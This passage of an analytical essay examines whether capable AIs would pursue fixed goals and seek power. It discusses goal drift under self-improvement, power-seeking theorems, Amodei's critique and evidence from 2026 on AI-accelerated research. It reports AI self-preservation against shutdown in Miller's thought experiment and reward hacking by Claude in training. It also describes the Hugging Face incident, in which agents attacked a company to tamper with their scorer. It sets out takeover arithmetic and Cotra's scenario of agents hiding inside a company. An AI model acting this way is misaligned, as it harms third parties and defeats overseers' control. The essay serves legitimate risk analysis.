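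One commenter on *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* thought that any pull towards a fixed goal, if it existed at all, would be tiny compared with the influence of the training data and procedure. The commenter noted that the reasoning behind such a pull would also seem to show that people are automatically strategic, and they aren't. Someone can spend sixty years wanting both to lose weight and to eat cake without ever merging the two desires into a formula. A defender of the reasoning could answer that people would settle such conflicts if they could edit their own brains, as an AI might. This seems fair, but then the argument depends on how well the AI can edit itself.

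Merging also settles only questions the parties already have views on. If neither Alice nor the werewolf has ever thought about galaxies, their compromise won't include a ranking of galaxies.

### Values for new occasions

Quintin Pope doubts that goals can be fixed in the way a wrapper mind requires. He thinks a learning system has a continuous spread of possible values, which depends strongly on the situation and changes as the system meets new situations.

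Suppose a woman has ordinary values such as "don't steal" and "be nice", and has to decide which charity to support. Her values don't help much, so she tries a new one, classical utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most happiness. It works well for choosing charities, but it also has implications for stealing and niceness, where her old values already worked well. She looks for cases where the new value conflicts with the old ones, and when she finds one, she can change the new value, limit it to questions about charity, or give it up. She might end up with a milder version, such as following whichever rules would generally make people happiest.

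This is roughly what we call moral philosophy, and Pope expects something like it in any learning system that acquires values. It differs from Gandhi's case because adopting the new value can serve the woman's existing values, as long as the change to her overall goals doesn't distort those values much.

Like Bensinger, Pope thinks that sufficiently rational parts of a mind should agree on a joint policy, so that the whole would act as though it had a utility function. But he thinks the parts can renegotiate that policy when the mind encounters a new domain. A FOOM would take an AI through many new domains in quick succession, and the outcome could depend on their order. If the woman had read about animal suffering before she read about poverty, she might have ended up with different principles as well as a different charity.

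Pope concludes that if human and AI values are both spread out like this, they can overlap partially, so an imperfectly aligned AI could still value much of what people value. Defenders of the argument will reply that a partial overlap is worth little under extreme optimisation. They can also accept Pope's account of how values develop and still expect an AI's values to stop changing once it runs out of new domains.

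A fixed goal could also arise if an AI that wasn't a wrapper mind decided to build one, because an agent with a single clear goal would manage a galaxy's resources more efficiently. One commenter, who agreed that human values aren't like a wrapper mind's, thought people might eventually want to build one too.

### Changing a goal to strike a bargain

Miller and colleagues show how an AI could do better according to its own utility function by getting rid of it, if other agents can see the change and react to it.

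In their story, programmers discover that their paperclip maximiser has made itself about as intelligent as a person, and they consider switching it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Suppose that, unchanged, it would have a 10 percent chance of surviving to make a million clips, or 100,000 on average. If the rewritten AI is sure to survive and spends half its resources on clips, it will make 500,000, so the rewrite scores higher under the old function.

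Miller and colleagues think that an AI will usually want to change its utility function only if it expects the change to help it do better by its old function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its function.

In another example, two agents bargain over how to split $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them visibly can't bear to get less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both adopt this preference, they can't agree on a split and both get nothing.

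A series of changes that each seem sensible can leave an AI working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their mixed function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip in the universe. The former paperclip maximiser has now promised to help eliminate paperclips, even though it approved both changes by the function it had at the time.

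The AI could have prevented this by adding a rule, when it made the first change, never to accept another change that looked worse by its original utility function. But it would have had to foresee the problem. Its allies would also want to know that it would still value thumbtacks after the next revision.

The pressure on an AI to change its goals is much stronger if many AIs are competing and barely surviving. Any AI that gives slightly more weight to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy gains an advantage. Miller and colleagues argue that the survivors might give up nearly all their original goals, and might even converge on almost the same utility function.

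These examples count against premise 4 as a universal rule, but they give little support to Millidge's argument, because the AI in each one has a definite utility function at every stage and changes it for good reasons. Miller and colleagues say their analysis doesn't weaken the arguments about the risks of AI.

They make an exception for an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around. It would have nobody to bargain with, so it probably wouldn't change its function. The pressure to change goals through bargaining therefore applies to an AI that rises more slowly among several strong competitors, not to one that undergoes a very fast FOOM.

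### The AI's own alignment problem

A LessWrong writer asked why the argument for catastrophe wouldn't also convince the AI. If people can't trust a more intelligent machine to share their goals, how can that machine trust the even more intelligent one it is about to build?

The workshop machine, if its utility function is learned, has trouble building a successor that understands the world much better than it does. It can't always copy its utility function to the successor, because the successor's better model of the world could cause an ontological crisis. It could train a new function on its own judgements of a million possible futures, but those judgements wouldn't determine how the function scores futures that only the successor can imagine. The machine would then face the same problem as the human engineers in premise 2.

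Millidge thinks the utility function has to grow along with the rest of the agent, because otherwise the agent will reach a limit on what it can evaluate and eventually on its abilities. But if the function grows, it may not stay the same function. He also wonders whether a FOOM (rapid, recursive self-improvement), or just a long drift, has some point beyond which nothing could keep the function stable.

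The limit seems real for complicated goals. A successor that could design a thousand new kinds of society would get little use from a function that could distinguish only three of them. A simple goal might not have to grow. A function that returns the number on a counter could stay the same size forever, while the AI used any amount of intelligence to raise the number and protect the counter. If that is right, self-improvement might be easiest for AIs with very simple goals, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to give an AI something like human values.

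Defenders can also say that the AI is much better placed than we are to preserve its goal. Its own utility function is the standard, so there is no gap between what it wants and what it can specify. It can copy itself exactly, run the copy in thousands of simulated situations, and inspect its own parameters directly. Some improvements, such as buying more chips or finding a faster search method, needn't change the utility function.

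But an exact copy is no more capable than the original, and an AI can look at billions of numbers without understanding them. One obstacle to formalising good reasoning, according to the survey *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that an agent which is part of the world has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other. The AI also can't compare its successor's verdicts with its own on questions it hasn't yet decided.

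An early experiment gives some idea of how hard this kind of self-modification is. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, who gave an AI model access to its own weights, the 27 billion numbers that store what it has learned. The model could edit them and test the results on practice maths problems, but it couldn't use ordinary training tools. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves.

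The gains didn't build on each other, because every session began with the original weights. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. The edits were also about maths, where answers can be checked, and a maths test probably wouldn't have shown a slight change in the model's goals.

The article mentions a more dramatic result from researchers at MIT, in which GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, edited 0.016 percent of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. In that case a strong model improved a weaker one, whereas an AI building its successor has to produce a model stronger than itself.

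### Slower, or only less predictable?

An AI that understood the risk of drift might still build a successor. Suppose the workshop machine could make a million paperclips by itself, while a successor could make ten million if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. The machine should build the successor if the chance of keeping the goal is above 10 percent. If the machine could make nine million by itself, the chance would have to be above 90 percent. So an AI has good reason to accept a large risk of drift when it has little power, but not when it already has most of what it wants.

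The risk of losing the goal adds up over several generations. If each successor could make ten times as many clips as the last and had a 90 percent chance of keeping the goal, every step would multiply the expected number of clips by nine. An AI that maximized only the expected number would take every step, even though the goal would have only about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten steps.

This assumes that a successor either keeps the original goal exactly or is useless for achieving it. If a successor with a slightly altered goal still made nearly as many paperclips, the risk to the machine's goal would be smaller. But if small differences become disastrous under extreme optimisation, as some of the arguments for catastrophe suggest, the successor is as dangerous to the machine's goal as the machine is to ours.

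The AI could also delay building its successor. Suppose a year of research would raise the chance of keeping its goal from 90 to 99 percent. If the AI planned to make paperclips for a billion years, the improvement would be worth a year's delay. But if there is also a 20 percent chance that a rival will overtake it or its developers will replace it during that year, its chance of success if it waits is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 percent. It then does better to build the successor now, with a 90 percent chance of success.

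The difficulty of keeping its goal fixed could slow down an AI that was secure and careful. This offers little reassurance, because an AI with no rivals and no fear of being switched off would already have escaped human control. An AI that wasn't secure would have reason to hurry, and one that didn't understand the problem would carry on regardless. The difficulty is more likely to make an AI's final goal harder to predict than to slow the AI down.

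This counts against premise 4 as a claim about the goal the AI starts with. Defenders could still make the weaker claim that the AI will have *some* stable goal once it is good enough at building successors, which is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. That claim requires the drift to stop at some point, either because the AI solves its own alignment problem or because it runs out of ways to improve. Until then, nobody could say what the AI was ultimately aiming for, and the AI itself might not know.

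The calculation also assumes that the AI makes the decision. At present, companies decide when to train a new model, and the old model's doubts about its successor wouldn't stop them.

### Self-improvement in 2026

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the process could involve people, AI agents, automatic tests and many computers, as long as each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. But AI help with research isn't enough to show that this is happening. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a similar test, in which a system has to help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. These gains also have to continue from one successor to the next.

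*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) models when a process like this would sustain itself. That depends on *elasticities*, which measure the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. In a simple case with one loop, suppose that making AI 1 percent more capable raises research output by 0.5 percent, and that 1 percent more research output makes the next AI 0.8 percent more capable. The product of these elasticities is 0.4, so an initial gain of 1 percent leads to further gains of 0.4 percent, 0.16 percent and so on, which bring the total to about 1.7 percent. If the product were 1.2, each gain would be bigger than the one before.

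Their rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad abilities, because AI systems might get much better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from the same month, likewise found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making them, but that existing studies don't show that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

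The most detailed evidence from inside a laboratory came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the speedup and attributed most of it to AI. People remained in control of the research and mainly used the models as assistants.

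The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the measured speed-up. They may have overestimated, or their work may not be what limits progress.

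Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical, and mentions that Anthropic had commissioned METR's work and was about to sell shares to the public.

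Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

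Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own figures, published on 18 November. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Without help, the agents complete 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involve writing code to run finished models.

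The important ideas still come mostly from people. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same day as the report, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One researcher said their own main idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

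Premise 1 is therefore more plausible than it was when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it. AI is speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, and METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. But a research team that doubles its speed with better tools hasn't necessarily started an explosion. The process looks more like Engelbart's team building tools than a lone program rewriting itself, although it is moving far faster.

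Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, a question that also matters for premise 4. If what improves is a company, with its people, models and computers, no single agent passes a utility function from one generation to the next. People choose what each new model should learn to do, and they can change that choice for the next model.

Models already have some influence on how their successors are trained, however. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. If the supervising models share a quirk in what they reward, they could pass it on to their successor without trying to preserve a goal.

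## Whether takeover requires a true utility function

An AI might try to take control of the world even if its goal drifts as it improves itself, or if its scores stop making sense far from its training data. Premise 5 is that the AI pursues its utility function competently and that most such functions make seizing control useful. Without an oracle, the AI has only a learned goal, which may be incomplete or may change. Critics and defenders of the argument disagree about how dangerous such an AI would be.

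### What power-seeking needs from a goal

Premise 5 relies on instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro defended in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. The workshop machine needs money, steel and electricity, and it needs people not to switch it off, whether its goal is to make paperclips or staples. These needs don't depend on where the goal came from.

Whether a machine has reason to take over does depend on its goal, though. A machine that wants 500 paperclips in a bin has little use for vast resources, while one that wants as many as possible can use everything it can reach. The goal must also extend far enough into the future, because taking over the world wouldn't help a machine that cares only about the next hour. The machine also has to be consistent enough that the later steps of a long plan don't undo the earlier ones.

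A utility oracle would help only with consistency. A function could score every possible state of the world perfectly and still assign value only to having 500 paperclips in the bin at noon. Even with this limited goal, a machine that maximised its *probability* of success could spend the morning finding new things to guard against.

### Minds whose aims keep changing

A commenter replying to nostalgebraist's question about fixed goals thought that a mind with no stable goal would still pursue most of the usual means to power. Suppose the workshop machine wants paperclips on Monday, staples on Tuesday and drawing pins on Wednesday. Each day it melts down what it made the day before, but it never has a reason to give away its steel or disconnect its power supply. After a year it might own every steelworks in the country but have almost no finished products.

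The commenter also argued that if an agent has very large effects, its actions must have added up to them, so its behaviour must have been at least roughly consistent. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether an AI with changing aims would ever have such effects.

A simple count gives some idea of how much it matters if an AI's aims change. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. If a ranking puts "switched off" first, swapping "switched off" with each of the other outcomes in turn gives nine rankings that favour staying on. If all rankings are equally likely, the AI will want to stay on nine times out of ten.

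Suppose the AI's aims change completely 20 times, and it faces this choice after each change. The chance that it chooses to stay on every time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. With 99 other outcomes instead of nine, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. So an AI with few options would need fairly stable aims to keep resisting shutdown, but one with many options might not. However, training doesn't choose rankings at random, and staying switched on falls far short of taking over the world.

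A LessWrong essayist is more hopeful about AIs with changing aims. The essayist thinks most AIs will have a *contextual utility function*, U(s, c), where s is a state of the world and c is the context in which the AI evaluates it. If c makes no difference, it is an ordinary utility function, and the essayist calls the agent monomaniacal. Yudkowsky has objected that an AI that wants a hundred things is just as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips. The essayist agrees, but uses "monomaniacal" for any agent that always wants the same things, however many there are.

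Some preferences that vary with context don't prevent planning. Someone who likes soup in winter and ice cream in summer can stock up on both. But suppose every January she fills her freezer with soup for July, and every July she throws it out to make room for ice cream for January. An AI that undoes its own plans in this way might abandon a takeover halfway. The essayist imagines a paperclip maximiser that earns money to make paperclips and then decides to destroy itself. It might also start to want money for its own sake and lose interest in the paperclips.

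The essayist expects contextual functions partly because they far outnumber ordinary ones. With ten states, five contexts and two possible scores, there are 2¹⁰ (1,024) ordinary utility functions and 2⁵⁰ contextual ones, so only about one function in a trillion gives the same scores in every context. This count is better evidence about networks before training than after it, because nearly all of these functions would be useless for getting anything done, and training selects against those. The essayist answers that an AI can do its training tasks perfectly and still have different goals in different contexts, and that training doesn't constrain how its goals change in situations it never covered.

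If that is right, the AI would be hard to predict but not necessarily safe. The essayist accepts this and concludes that human extinction would be a "hard call" rather than an easy one, and that a very capable AI could still do a lot of harm.

### Short-sighted agents

Millidge thinks that whether an AI with a mangled utility function could take over depends on how much the damage harms its abilities and its pursuit of power, and that this probably depends on how short-sighted the AI is.

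Researchers often make a reinforcement learning system short-sighted by giving it a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose a takeover would give an AI 100 units of control after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the takeover is worth 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 units now, so the AI would rather have a single unit immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 61 units now, so the AI would turn down 60 immediate units in favor of the takeover.

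The difference is even bigger if control lasts. Suppose the AI can either do its job and earn 1 unit per step forever, or take over and earn nothing for 50 steps, then 100 units per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the job is worth 10 and the takeover about 5, so the AI does its job. With a discount factor of 0.99, the job is worth 100 and the takeover about 6,050. The AI would then attempt the takeover even if it had only a 2 percent chance of success and got nothing if it failed.

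This supports Millidge's point, but short-sightedness protects people only if takeover is slow. If a more capable AI could take over in 10 steps, as it might after a FOOM, the takeover would be worth about 349 to the short-sighted AI, or 35 times as much as its job. Developers also have a reason to build far-sighted AIs, because an AI that gives little weight to outcomes 50 steps away wouldn't be much use on a project that takes 500 steps.

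### Zealots and pseudo-agents

Even a far-sighted AI might not pursue its goal at every opportunity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people use "goal-directed" to mean several different things. Utility maximisation seems to lead quickly to an interest in controlling everything, at least if the goal isn't easily satisfied or limited to the near future. In her example, one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. They could both have a world of red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they will compete for energy.

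Grace thinks this zealotry comes from applying one evaluation consistently to everything. A system that lacks this consistency can promote an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. She calls such systems *pseudo-agents*. Maximising utility perfectly would take more computation than any physical machine could perform, so every real goal-directed system, including humans, is a pseudo-agent to some degree.

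One of her examples is a thermostat. A slightly better one might adjust the heating more cleverly, and a better one still might open and close the windows. Much further along, a system could buy research, influence your culture and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. But an AI could be very useful without going that far. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It could tidy the house reliably and never look for strange new ways to make houses tidy.

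Companies may also prefer AIs that fall well short of maximising utility. If maximisers are hard to use without destructive side effects, customers will want more limited systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace acknowledges that companies might still build AIs with more agency than is good for society, because other people would bear some of the harm.

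Grace also doubts that an inconsistent AI would necessarily turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas. She suspects that changes like this are rarer than ones that do make an AI more consistent, but she isn't sure.

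Grace's argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would seek control, but a weaker reason to expect that none would. No dictator has had a utility oracle, and Grace herself finds people close enough to utility maximisers to be alarming. A pseudo-agent could take over if it happened to be ambitious and persistent about the things that matter for doing so, even if its other preferences were inconsistent.

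### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs will tend to seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems leave large gaps. He begins by separating three claims about instrumental convergence:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as power, would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
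- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires an AI that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

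In one of the earliest models, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions and imagine a superintelligent agent that tries to maximise the sum of its utilities across them. At each step, the agent decides how to distribute its resources among the regions and what to do in each. The model shows roughly that the agent will be willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and will prefer to do so if it can get more utility by using the resources elsewhere. This would endanger any people living in the drained region. But Thorstad argues that results like this rest on assumptions about what the agent values, and that the model doesn't show whether a real AI would be so indifferent.

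In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a different kind of result, which assumes that an agent receives rewards according to some reward function. They showed that rearranging any desirable reward function can produce many undesirable ones. This resembles the earlier count of rankings for and against being switched off. Thorstad objects that developers won't choose a reward function at random, and we want to know what will happen given the choices they will actually make. Choosing the right reward function may be difficult, but showing that it is requires a separate argument.

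He also complains that these models treat the AI as both very wise and very foolish. They assume it is clever enough to defeat humanity, but represent it with simple reinforcement learning, which most psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. Existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't assume that a superintelligent one would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong.

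Thorstad's bank example works even if the person's preferences are consistent. Suppose her utility function adds 10 points for a stolen fortune and subtracts 50 for robbing people to get it. Her choices may be coherent, but she won't rob the bank. A true utility function therefore isn't enough to make an AI seize power, even if it makes doing so more likely. Defenders can appeal to premise 2, since an AI that hasn't retained the values its designers tried to instil may not subtract the 50 points. But then the case for catastrophe rests mostly on the difficulty of instilling values, and the theorems add little.

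### Tasks that need persistence

The tasks that people want AIs to do may themselves require the AIs to pursue goals. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, argues that an AI capable of original science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer would have to be approximately *consequentialist*, meaning that it would choose actions for the sake of a future outcome.

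They start by distinguishing two ways to ask for a cake. You can give exact instructions for every step, or you can ask for a cake and let someone else work out how to make it. Nobody can give exact instructions for curing cancer, because nobody knows how. We can only describe the result we want, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

The AI will also meet unfamiliar obstacles. It can't have memorised a solution to each, so it has to work out new strategies, and the only thing they are sure to share is that they lead towards the cure. Under the report's formal definition of a consequentialist goal, once you know the relevant future state of the world, you learn nothing more about whether the AI succeeded from knowing which actions led to it. Whether the AI has followed a rule such as "always act kindly", by contrast, depends on what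 it did along the way.

This is a much better argument for consistent pursuit than the claim that rationality guarantees a utility function. It doesn't need an oracle, and the authors say the AI need not be "optimally goal-directed" in every situation. They think an AI good enough at these tasks will be dangerous if it is misaligned, and that training based on its behaviour can't specify its goals precisely.

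The argument also supports a long horizon, since such projects take years, but it gives less support to a wide scope. A team that spends ten years curing a disease has to be persistent and resourceful, but it doesn't have to care about the rest of the universe. An AI could similarly be consequentialist about its project and stop when the project ended.

The LessWrong post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* similarly suggests that people will prefer AIs with a restricted set of possible actions, because nobody wants to lose all their digital resources to a malfunctioning system. An AI programmer could be as good as a human one while caring only about the quality of its code. People may also want AIs to follow moral rules instead of calculating what would be best for the world, since even an AI with the right values could get the calculation wrong. The post accepts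 that these reasons get weaker as AIs approach superintelligence.

### Amodei's hidden assumption

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of Millidge's objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In the usual argument, as he describes it, developers train an AI on a wide variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them, so the AI learns to seek power in general and then does so in the real world at people's expense.

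He thinks this is a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for a proof. He writes that one of its most important hidden assumptions is that AI models pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complex. Models learn a wide range of humanlike motivations and personas from human writing, and later training seems mostly to select among these instead of giving the model a completely new goal. Training can also teach a model *how* to do its tasks, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

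Amodei still sees a serious risk, based on what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimistic view. AI models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to complete longer tasks, and some will be destructive. If a very capable AI has a few behaviours that are coherent, persistent and destructive, that could be enough for a catastrophe.

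An AI might try to take over without having a utility function that covers the whole universe. It might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel against people. It might conclude that it's in a video game and has to defeat all the other players, or that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they could achieve by it. In each case, though, the AI would have to stick to its strange idea for long enough to act on it.

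Amodei supports this with an experiment in which Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and in his account it then decided that it must be a bad person and behaved destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments, so that cheating no longer implied that Claude was bad. The experiment suggests that a model's idea of its own character can matter more than any particular goal, though it doesn't show how a much more capable model would behave.

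### Replies to Amodei

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi calls Amodei's essay good in many respects and says it is aimed at readers who know the basics but haven't thought much about the subject. Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post disagreed. That discussion also raises the possibility that an AI without superintelligence might take over. Such an AI would be less able to control the consequences, so people would be more likely to die even if it didn't want to kill them.

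A critic on LessWrong argued that power-seeking is a general feature of competition, visible in markets, games, biology and computer security. Today's models may not seek power, because they aren't very powerful. But if someone built a strong AI that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did. On this view, we could learn little about the AIs that matter from Amodei's observations of Claude's psychology.

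A defender of Amodei replied that an AI can know about an incentive without acting on it. Suppose developers ask an AI to write some software. If the AI is trying to maximise the probability that the software gets written, it has a reason to consider taking over the world. But if training has shaped it to do the kinds of things that produce good code, it might understand the argument for taking over and still carry on coding. People often respond to such arguments the same way.

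The defender admits that people use both trained judgement and goal-directed reasoning. Experts in established fields mostly rely on trained judgement and do worse if they try to work everything out from first principles, but nobody could have reached the Moon without reasoning backwards from the goal. So the disagreement is about how much original work future AIs will do, and whether developers can confine the goal-directed reasoning this produces to a particular task. The critic's point about competition is harder to answer, but it concerns what developers will choose to build, and doesn't show that every capable AI would seek power.

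### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked, not to steal the answers.

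A shorter summary by Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents most often gave this reason for joining the attack, and that they wanted the information so they could trick or tamper with the scorer. Some had other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The agents therefore did real harm without any evident goal for the world as a whole. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI …* describes their behaviour as roughly "score-seeking" and finds no sign that they were hiding their motives to achieve a long-term aim. But pursuing a test score gave them a reason to seek information that people hadn't given them, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, which is odd behaviour for an agent that only wants to maximise its own score.

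Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She worries that future agents could secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, recruit more capable models, and gradually gain control as the company delegated more of its work to them. Agents wouldn't need a plan for the galaxy to do this, but they would have to persist for much longer and hide their activity from people. Cotra says the agents in July weren't trying very hard to do either.

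One incident can't show how often AIs with limited goals will cause harm, or whether these agents would have sought more control after getting the scores they wanted. They were already working on hacking tasks, so attacking a company was a smaller step for them than it would be for an AI that manages a warehouse. One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and other models might behave differently. The investigators also concentrated on a single week and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the records. They could have missed a longer-term goal, particularly one the attacking agents never wrote down.
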